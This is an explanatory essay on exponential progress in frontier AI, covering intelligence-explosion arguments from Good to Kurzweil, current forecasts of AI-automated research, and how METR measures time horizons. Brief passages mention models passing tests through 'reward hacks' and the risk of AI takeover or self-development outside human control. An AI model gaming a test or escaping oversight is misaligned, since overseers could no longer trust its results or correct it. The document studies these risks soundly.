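# Exponential Progress in Frontier AI: How Its Pace Is Read and How People React

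## Exponential growth and where the idea of an AI threshold came from

Exponential progress in frontier AI means that measures of the strongest AI systems multiply by roughly the same factor over equal periods of time. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade. Its examples of what AI had done by late 2026 include finding and drafting fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and moving a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

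Many people who work on AI now think that a threshold is near, beyond which progress would become far faster or far harder to control. The statistician I. J. Good published the same expectation in 1965, when no machine came close to justifying it. Whether a growth curve contains a threshold depends on its shape.

### The shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it starts at h and takes time d to double (its doubling time), it reaches h × 2^(t/d) after time t.

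A common yardstick for AI is the time horizon, which is the length of task that researchers estimate a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. If the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 7 months, it doubles about 3.4 times in two years and reaches about 11 hours. With a doubling time of 4 months, it doubles six times and reaches 64 hours. Shortening the doubling time by three months therefore makes the time horizon about six times longer after two years, and about 35 times longer after four.

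Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is slow by the standards of AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that training compute doubled every 5 to 6 months between 2010 and 2024, and that the difficulty of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 7 months. At the 7-month rate, difficulty more than triples each year and rises more than a thousandfold in six years. The paper adds that nobody yet knows whether the task trend carries over to real-world work.

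On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots up. On a logarithmic chart, where the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, it forms a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the early internet to show the difference. Hardly anyone noticed when it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers in two years during the 1980s, but everyone noticed a decade later when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years. Both increases are fourfold, so they have the same height on a logarithmic chart.

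An exponential curve has no corner that could mark a threshold, because from every point on it the past looks flat and the future looks steep. Kurzweil wrote in *Reinventing humanity* that growth turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve", but where the knee appears depends on the chart's scale. Stretching the vertical axis tenfold moves it to an earlier date.

Unlike an exponential, two other curves have special points. An S-curve looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. In its simplest version, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity is still growing at 99% of its original rate, which is why the early part of the curve looks exponential.

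In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before, so the second takes 6.3 months and the third 5.67. All the doubling times together add up to 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into less than six years, and the curve passes every finite value before month 70. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. The quantity after t months is its starting value times (70 ÷ (70 − t))^6.58, and mathematicians call the division by zero at t = 70 a singularity.

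A shrinking doubling time does not always lead to a singularity. If the doubling time halved every ten years, the quantity would become enormous but stay finite on every date. The example reaches a singularity because each doubling shortens the wait for the next by a fixed proportion.

The table shows four versions of the one-hour time horizon. The S-curve starts with a 7-month doubling time and has an invented ceiling of 1,000 hours.

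| Months from start | Steady 7-month doubling | Steady 4-month doubling | 7 months, shrinking by a tenth each time | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 24 | 11 | 64 | 16 | 11 |
| 48 | 116 | 4,096 | about 2,000 | 104 |
| 60 | 380 | 32,768 | about 363,000 | 276 |

After two years, the S-curve is about 1% below the steady exponential, far too small a gap to show up in any real measurement of AI ability. Even the hyperbolic curve, which heads for infinity, is only 50% higher than the exponential. The data at that stage fit all three curves about equally well, so anyone arguing for a ceiling or a runaway has to argue from causes. Genewein and colleagues expect that in any finite physical system, frictions would turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before the singularity. They say nobody knows at what point those frictions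 would start to slow AI that automates AI research.

### From computing power to ability

The best-documented exponentials in AI are in its inputs. Genewein and colleagues combine three: computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. A more efficient algorithm reaches the same result with less computation, so it works like extra hardware. The product of the three factors is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". They stress that each factor is uncertain and the product even more so. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten more years.

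Researchers usually measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with an agreed way of scoring. To relate ability to computing power, they use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs. In a typical scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's error by the same fraction. If that fraction is a tenth, three tenfold increases lower an error of 100 to 90, then 81, then 73, so a thousand times more compute reduces the error by about a quarter.

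The usefulness of a lower error rate depends on what it makes possible. A model that gets 1% of the steps in a task wrong, and cannot recover from a mistake, will complete a 69-step task about half the time. If its error rate halves, it will complete a 138-step task equally often. So when the error rate keeps shrinking by a constant fraction, the length of task the model can complete can grow exponentially, while its score on a fixed benchmark levels off as it approaches 100%.

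Genewein and colleagues therefore leave the question open. Exponential growth in compute gives only linear progress if each equal step in ability requires multiplying compute again, but exponential progress if ability rises in proportion to compute. Anything in between is also possible. They note that scaling laws have predicted well over limited ranges, though some simple ones have failed. The case for faster-than-exponential growth rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors and, in the full sense of the term, do so without human help. The history of the AI threshold begins with this idea.

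### Good's last invention

Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by stating that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a passage often quoted since, he defined it as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

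Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his expectation that the machine would incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up better, since today's frontier models are very large artificial neural networks. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) records that Alan Turing had raised the same general worry in 1951, when he argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control.

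Good's argument relies on recursion, not a growth curve. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) laid out its steps: AI at human level, AI beyond the most intelligent human, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each is supposed to lead to the next unless a "defeater" intervenes: a disaster, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. The argument depends most on the last step, which needs more support than Good gave it. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows without limit. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain stays below 25%, even over infinitely many generations.

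Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. If computing speed doubles every two years of design work and AI systems take over the designing, they will run twice as fast after two years, so the next doubling will take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. By the same kind of sum that gave 70 months above, speed would become infinite within four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits rule this out, but they probably leave a great deal of room above human speed. Still, in 2010 he thought that the real obstacle was finding the right algorithms, that nobody had come close to finding them, and that human-level AI within three decades would be a surprise.

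### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Because he knew enthusiasts had been making similar claims for decades, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, four years of that window remain.

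Vinge based his prediction mostly on hardware. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence (AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement) and said the first three depended largely on better computers, which had been improving along a remarkably steady curve. Most participants at a 1992 workshop estimated that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than people assumed, in which case the computers of the time might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

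Vinge's singularity is the point beyond which people can no longer predict events with their existing models of the world, because something more intelligent than they are is driving those events. It does not require any quantity to become infinite. Vinge expected warning signs, including the automation of higher and higher-level jobs, but thought the singularity itself would probably surprise even the researchers involved.

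Vinge also described what would happen if his prediction was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex chips. The world would have very powerful machines, but superhuman intelligence would never emerge from them, and people might remember the period as a golden age.

### Kurzweil's law

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) presented this expectation as a law and attached dates to it. He argued that people picture the future by extending the present pace in a straight line, whereas technology speeds up because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He claimed that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Doubling every decade gives closer to 15,000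 years; his figure is higher because he assumed that the doublings would speed up. The larger difficulty is that a "year of progress", unlike a calculation per second, is not a definite unit.

The computing evidence is more solid. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century, and found that the line curved upwards even on a logarithmic chart. The doubling time was three years until 1950, two years until 1966, and one year by the time of the essay. Two feedback loops explain this. Better computers add to the knowledge of how to build computers, which by itself produces exponential growth. Spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise.

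Kurzweil used the fitted curve and an estimate of the brain's capacity (20 million billion calculations per second) to predict that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049. At one doubling a year, an error of a factor of 1,000 in the brain estimate would move each date by only ten years. Errors in the doubling time would move the dates far more.

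Kurzweil accepted that exponential growth in any single technology eventually runs out of room. He thought Moore's law followed an S-curve and would end by 2019. But computing had already moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits, with each taking over as the one before approached its limit, and he expected three-dimensional chips to come next. On this view, the long exponential is a chain of S-curves. This is a fair description of the twentieth century, but it doesn't guarantee that another technology will be ready when integrated circuits reach their limit.

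Kurzweil conceded that hardware alone would not be enough. He thought the most compelling source for the software was the brain, which he expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to be able to scan by 2030. Developers instead built the frontier models of 2026 by training them on vast amounts of data. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil later forecast that AI would do everything a human can do by 2029 and that the Singularity would arrive in 2045. Despite the name, growth rates in Kurzweil's Singularity stay finite, but unenhanced humans would perceive the change as a break.

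### Urban's stick figure

*The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) brought these ideas to a popular readership on the blog Wait But Why. Urban opens with a stick figure on a graph of human progress over time, just before the line turns almost vertical, and asks what it feels like to stand there. He then changes the drawing to show that a person on a time graph cannot see what lies to the right, so standing there probably feels quite normal.

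Urban gives several reasons people dismiss forecasts of drastic change. They expect the next thirty years to resemble the last thirty. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, as a small piece of a large circle does. Progress comes in S-curves, so a few years of slow progress can hide the longer trend. People also learn from experience to treat recent rates of change as normal.

The stick-figure drawing is a sound warning against complacency, because feeling that life is normal is no evidence that nothing is coming. But feeling that a steep rise is about to begin is no evidence of one either. An exponential looks the same from every point on it, so an artist could just as reasonably have put the figure at the foot of the cliff in 1950 or 1990.

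Urban took most of his predictions from others. Following Kurzweil, he expected a $1,000 computer to rival the brain's raw power by 2025. Such computers had improved a thousandfold each decade, from a trillionth of human level in 1985 to a thousandth in 2015, so one more decade at that rate would close the gap. That rate requires doubling every year; at the two-year doubling Urban cites for Moore's law, the last thousandfold gain would have taken until about 2035. For human-level AI, he relied on a survey of several hundred scientists, whose median answer for when it would become more likely than not was 2040. Knowledge at Wharton's report on a later talk by Urban gives a median date of 2060 for superintelligence.

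Urban's own illustration is much faster and rests on Good's recursion. In it, a computer takes decades to reach a four-year-old's understanding. Within an hour of that, it unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics, and ninety minutes later it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Urban presents this as something that could happen and gives no calculation for the hour or the ninety minutes.

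## Three readings of the pace of AI progress

People who expect very different futures for AI often start from the same chart. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a chart of how much of its own research its models carry out. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share the models completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extended the chart's lines and arrived at a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in late 2027, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, looked at the same chart and saw no sign that an intelligence explosion was close.

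*When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same split. Some observers think using AI in AI research is the start of Good's feedback loop, and others compare it to the switch from paper to digital spreadsheets.

Most of the disagreement is between three readings. The first is that AI is improving along a steady exponential and will soon reach a level that changes everything. The second is that the exponential itself is getting steeper because AI now helps to build AI. The third is that progress is fast but will slow, or that its effects will take decades to arrive. Some people hold parts of more than one reading.

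### A steady curve and a near threshold

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the shortest version of the first case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. His main premise is that for over a decade, models have become more capable with more computing power, a pattern described by scaling laws. In four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, and Amodei sees similar gains in fields from biology to law. He concludes that if the scaling laws hold for another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase he coined in 2024 for millions of copies of a model that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields.

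This argument doesn't depend on the curve steepening. Water heated at a constant rate still reaches its boiling point, and a steady rise in ability can likewise reach a level where the consequences change sharply.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, had made the same case from benchmarks in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). Schrittwieser compared talk of an AI bubble to the first weeks of Covid-19, when commentators treated a pandemic as a remote possibility although anyone could extrapolate the curve of infections. Schrittwieser argued that people were similarly seeing AI make programming mistakes and concluding that it would never program well, even though AI writing programs at all had been science fiction a few years earlier.

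Schrittwieser relied on two sources. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had found that the time horizon was doubling every seven months. On GDPval, an OpenAI test based on work from 44 occupations, the best model came close to matching experienced professionals. Extending these trends, Schrittwieser predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026, and that models would often outperform experts by the end of 2027. The first prediction has held up reasonably well on test tasks. By September 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, the best systems were completing AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

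Amodei's argument is weakest where it moves from rising ability to a "country of geniuses." He treats scaling laws as predictions of general cognitive ability, which is a stronger claim than that they predict a model's error. The evidence for this claim is that ability has kept rising with compute. That is a good reason to expect further gains next year, but much weaker evidence that those gains will be enough to produce a country of geniuses.

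Amodei uses the pace mainly to argue for new laws. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses. While the risks were still unclear, Anthropic supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei thinks that stage ended with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. He now wants rules like those for aircraft. Outside experts would test the largest models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a release. He says governments may need to go further if frontier models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

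### A curve that steepens

Chan and 21 co-authors revisited Good's recursion in September 2026, this time with numbers. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Greek outlet Infocom reported that the company researchers signed in a personal capacity.

Chan and colleagues argue that as AI systems get better at AI research, they add to the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. If this feedback loop is strong enough, years of progress could fit into months. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use an improved model in its research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years because it requires factories and construction.

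A rough estimate shows how large the new workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token figure is off by a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI reaches expert level without costing more to run than today's systems.

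Even 20 million researchers might not speed up progress for long, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Chan and colleagues represent the returns to research effort with a number, r. If AI does all the research and r is below 1, progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant, and if it is above 1, the pace keeps rising. The paper relies on an analysis of historical data by Ho and Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI.

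In the paper's model, software quality A grows at the rate c × A^(1 + λ − β), where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research labour helps, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the ratio λ ÷ β is r. The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies its proportional growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

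This is hyperbolic growth. Adding up the doubling times, as in the earlier example that gave 70 months, produces a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.24 months, so the formula reaches infinity in under 19 months. Chan and colleagues say this is impossible in practice because hardware speed is limited and some problems can't be solved until others are. Also, economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

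The estimates of r are uncertain enough that the opposite result is possible. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates too high. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

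Chan and colleagues list further brakes:

- Researchers need computing power to test ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Nobody yet knows whether they do.
- The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present pace after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because software checks the answers quickly, but biology may have to wait for slower and costlier experiments.
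- Training runs can take three months or more, and it is unclear how far developers can shorten them or improve a model without a new one.
- Some research tasks may resist automation, and there is no good data on which ones or how much they would hold back the rest.

They find a coherent path to an explosion that fits the existing evidence. They think productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to set one off, though newer systems are probably getting close.

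In November several forecasters shortened their AI timelines, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that this implied a far larger speed-up for the researchers themselves.

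Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the increase in labour it would require. Capability depends on both computing power and algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra thinks that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

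The same arithmetic gives a reason for doubt. If Cotra is right, making researchers ten times faster has only doubled the pace of progress, and the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain that pace.

Lifland and colleagues, including Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, moved their forecasts earlier in response to METR's report. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They published quickly and warned that their models might contain errors, but they used several methods. One assumes no further acceleration, extending Anthropic's recent pace in a straight line, and still gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from the speed-ups reported by staff gives a date of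 mid-2028.

Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In a series of lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argued that capabilities would probably grow much faster within a year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has begun to automate mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes an interview in which Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He had changed his mind because of METR's report and how well AI was doing at research in mathematics and computer science.

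The one-in-three figure is a judgement. Christiano says that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events can supply a probability for the related risk of an AI takeover, and the same is true here. Some people had reached similar views before METR's report. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved.

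### Fast progress without a runaway

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, expects AI progress to be "incredibly rapid" by the standards of almost any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argues that it won't become a runaway process. He distinguishes five types of self-improvement. In the mildest, AI makes human researchers more productive. In the next three, AI works with increasing autonomy, but each gain is harder than the last. Returns accelerate only in the fifth, which Naam doubts AI will reach without a major conceptual breakthrough. He calculates that the feedback from self-improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

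Naam thinks AI is already superhuman in narrow areas. In chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming, software can generate unlimited practice material and check the answers almost perfectly. Success there may not carry over to other human work. Even the best models need far more training data than people do, have trouble learning from ongoing experience, and fail at some tasks that people find easy. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

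### Limits on money, chips and power

Another argument that progress will slow is that investment may not be able to keep growing this fast. If investment in AI hardware keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a project that costs $10 billion in 2026 would cost nearly $1 trillion in 2031 and $38 trillion in 2035, which is more than the United States now produces in a year. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies are already investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Revenue from AI could fund more investment, but AI would have to transform much of the economy before it earned enough to sustain this growth for many more years.

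Chips and electricity also limit growth in computing power. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. In early 2025 it still used its most advanced production lines mainly for mobile phone chips, so AI companies could expand quickly by taking over that capacity. After that, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC and its rivals build factories. If AI chips used 4% of US electricity, ten times as many of the same chips would need 40%. More efficient chips would reduce that figure, but power stations take years to build. Growth in computing power therefore seems likely to slow sometime between about 2028 and 2032.

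If investment stopped growing, effective compute would still increase, but more slowly. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, a tenfold rise would take about 18 months instead of about a year if nothing else changed. It would take nearly three years if the gain from algorithms also fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year because researchers had less new hardware for their experiments.

People who expect an early threshold use this argument too. If growth in the inputs has to slow around 2030, AI is most likely to take over AI research before then, while computing power is still growing quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expect growth in training compute and human labour to slow, and think this would slow progress if AI contributed nothing to the research. They disagree with the sceptics about how much AI will contribute. A software-driven explosion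 would happen on hardware that companies already have, so a ceiling on investment would not prevent it, though a shortage of computing power for experiments might.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" in a sense that allows for enormous change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. A few months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they had to explain that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

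Their case rests on the delay between a new capability and its effects. Narayanan explained this delay in a July 2026 talk to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* Researchers first improve the methods, companies turn the methods into products, and early users learn how to work with them. Finally, organisations and professions change around the technology. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has not really begun even in software engineering, where people took up AI agents early.

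Factories went through these stages with electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first put electric power where the steam engine had been, with disappointing results. The benefits came when they realised they could send electricity wherever they needed it, and so arrange the whole factory around the assembly line. The change took 40 years and also involved new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws.

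Narayanan concludes that AI's effects will spread at a similar speed "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He argues that even then, no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

In September, Narayanan applied similar reasoning to AI research when commenting on Anthropic's chart. A researcher who delegates a task to AI has not necessarily automated it. Automating every task would still leave the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and so hard to delegate. Greater output also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Individual scientists have become more productive, while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. Narayanan suspects that AI makes this worse because people who use similar models tend to arrive at similar ideas.

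The history of electricity is good evidence about how quickly hospitals or law firms will change, but weaker evidence about AI companies, whose staff build the technology, use it and can reorganise their work around it. Chan and colleagues add that AI research is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and offers a large competitive reward to whoever automates it first.

Slow adaptation can also make fast progress more dangerous. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

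### Where the readings agree

Everyone cited here expects AI to keep improving. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is unsure whether an intelligence explosion will happen and how much the question matters in practice. He thinks AI already exceeds people in many respects and will look godlike by 2040 with or without an explosion.

Optimists about the pace also accept some of the sceptics' evidence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Someone who agrees can still expect superintelligence soon if they think researchers, or AI systems themselves, will find a way to supply the missing abilities.

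Another shared view is that AI does not yet run its own development, and that letting it do so without human control would be a mistake. Narayanan thinks it would be better to regulate such a closed loop than to limit computing power. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, complains that fear of AI self-improvement is turning into hostility towards any use of AI in AI research. Yet in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) he supports laws to keep humans in practical control of AI companies.

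Amodei shares Narayanan's view that institutions are slow. A new drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through American or European regulators, and Amodei expects AI to overwhelm the regulatory system unless governments reform it. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

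Some of the remaining disagreement is only apparent, because people are predicting different events. Amodei predicts when AI will reach a certain level of ability, while Lifland and colleagues predict when a company will no longer need human researchers. Narayanan expects the reorganisation of work to take decades. AI could surpass human researchers in 2027 and still take until 2050 to change how hospitals run. Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes the arrival of a capability, its effects on the physical world, and the point after which people can no longer change course.

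### The questions that divide them

Four disagreements are real.

The case for a steady rise to a threshold depends on benchmarks that track general ability. Even forecasters who expect an early threshold have doubts about the most famous benchmark, the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that forecasting from it has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what task length would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length would.

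METR concluded that AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI then released richer data about its own models and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If OpenAI's result is typical, the case that AI progress is accelerating loses much of its recent support.

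In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI reliably completes much shorter tasks there than benchmarks suggest. This gap matters a great deal if AI's ability at work is also growing more slowly than its test scores, but less if the gap is only a delay, since seven doublings would close even a hundredfold gap.

Schrittwieser thinks people fail to see where an exponential is heading until it gets there. Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress, but he points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move a forecast date dramatically. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

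## What the capability curves measure and what shape they have

Most forecasts of an early threshold extrapolate one of three measurements. The time horizon compares AI models with skilled people on timed tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its developer trains it for any particular use. All three show large gains since 2022, but they give different estimates of how much progress sped up in 2026.

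### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on tasks. The first version of its chart, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest involves picking, from four file names, the file most likely to contain a password. A nine-minute task involves fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task involves making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

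Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. This excludes failed attempts, which made up almost half of the attempts on the largest group of tasks.

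Each AI model then gets the same instructions, along with software that lets it run commands and edit files, and a program scores the result. METR runs every task six times, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers also look for "reward hacks", in which a model gets a passing score through a loophole without doing the work.

Models succeed at most short tasks and fail at most long ones. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which gives the probability p that the model completes a task that takes people time t:

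p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the model has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h.

A model with h = 4 hours and β = 0.6 has a σ(−0.6), or 35%, chance of success on an eight-hour task, which is one doubling longer than h. On a one-hour task, two doublings shorter than h, its chance is σ(1.2), or 77%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which σ(x) = 0.8, which gives x = ln 4 = 1.39. Dividing by β gives 2.31 doublings, a factor of about five, so the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found the same fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in their data.

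METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the line rises by 1.71 doublings a year, the horizon doubles every 7 months (12 ÷ 1.71).

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR times people who are new to the project, so a model with a four-hour horizon can't necessarily replace four hours of an experienced employee's time. When METR tried the method on repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, four hours of a contractor's time could correspond to 13 to 48 minutes of a maintainer's. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work.

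### How fast the time horizon has doubled

The first result, in March 2025, covered 13 models released since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Across the models, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues suspected that growth had sped up in 2024 but had data on few models from that period. Extending the trend, they expected models to reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

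That forecast can remain useful despite large errors in the level of the curve. If every measurement were ten times too high, the date would be 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years at seven months per doubling. Errors in the growth rate matter more. Going from 50 minutes to 167 hours takes 7.6 doublings, which would take until about the summer of 2029 at seven months per doubling, but only until about May 2027 at three and a half.

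In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and kept the method. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The table shows how uneven the growth has been. The horizons come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last column is calculated from the dates.

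| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

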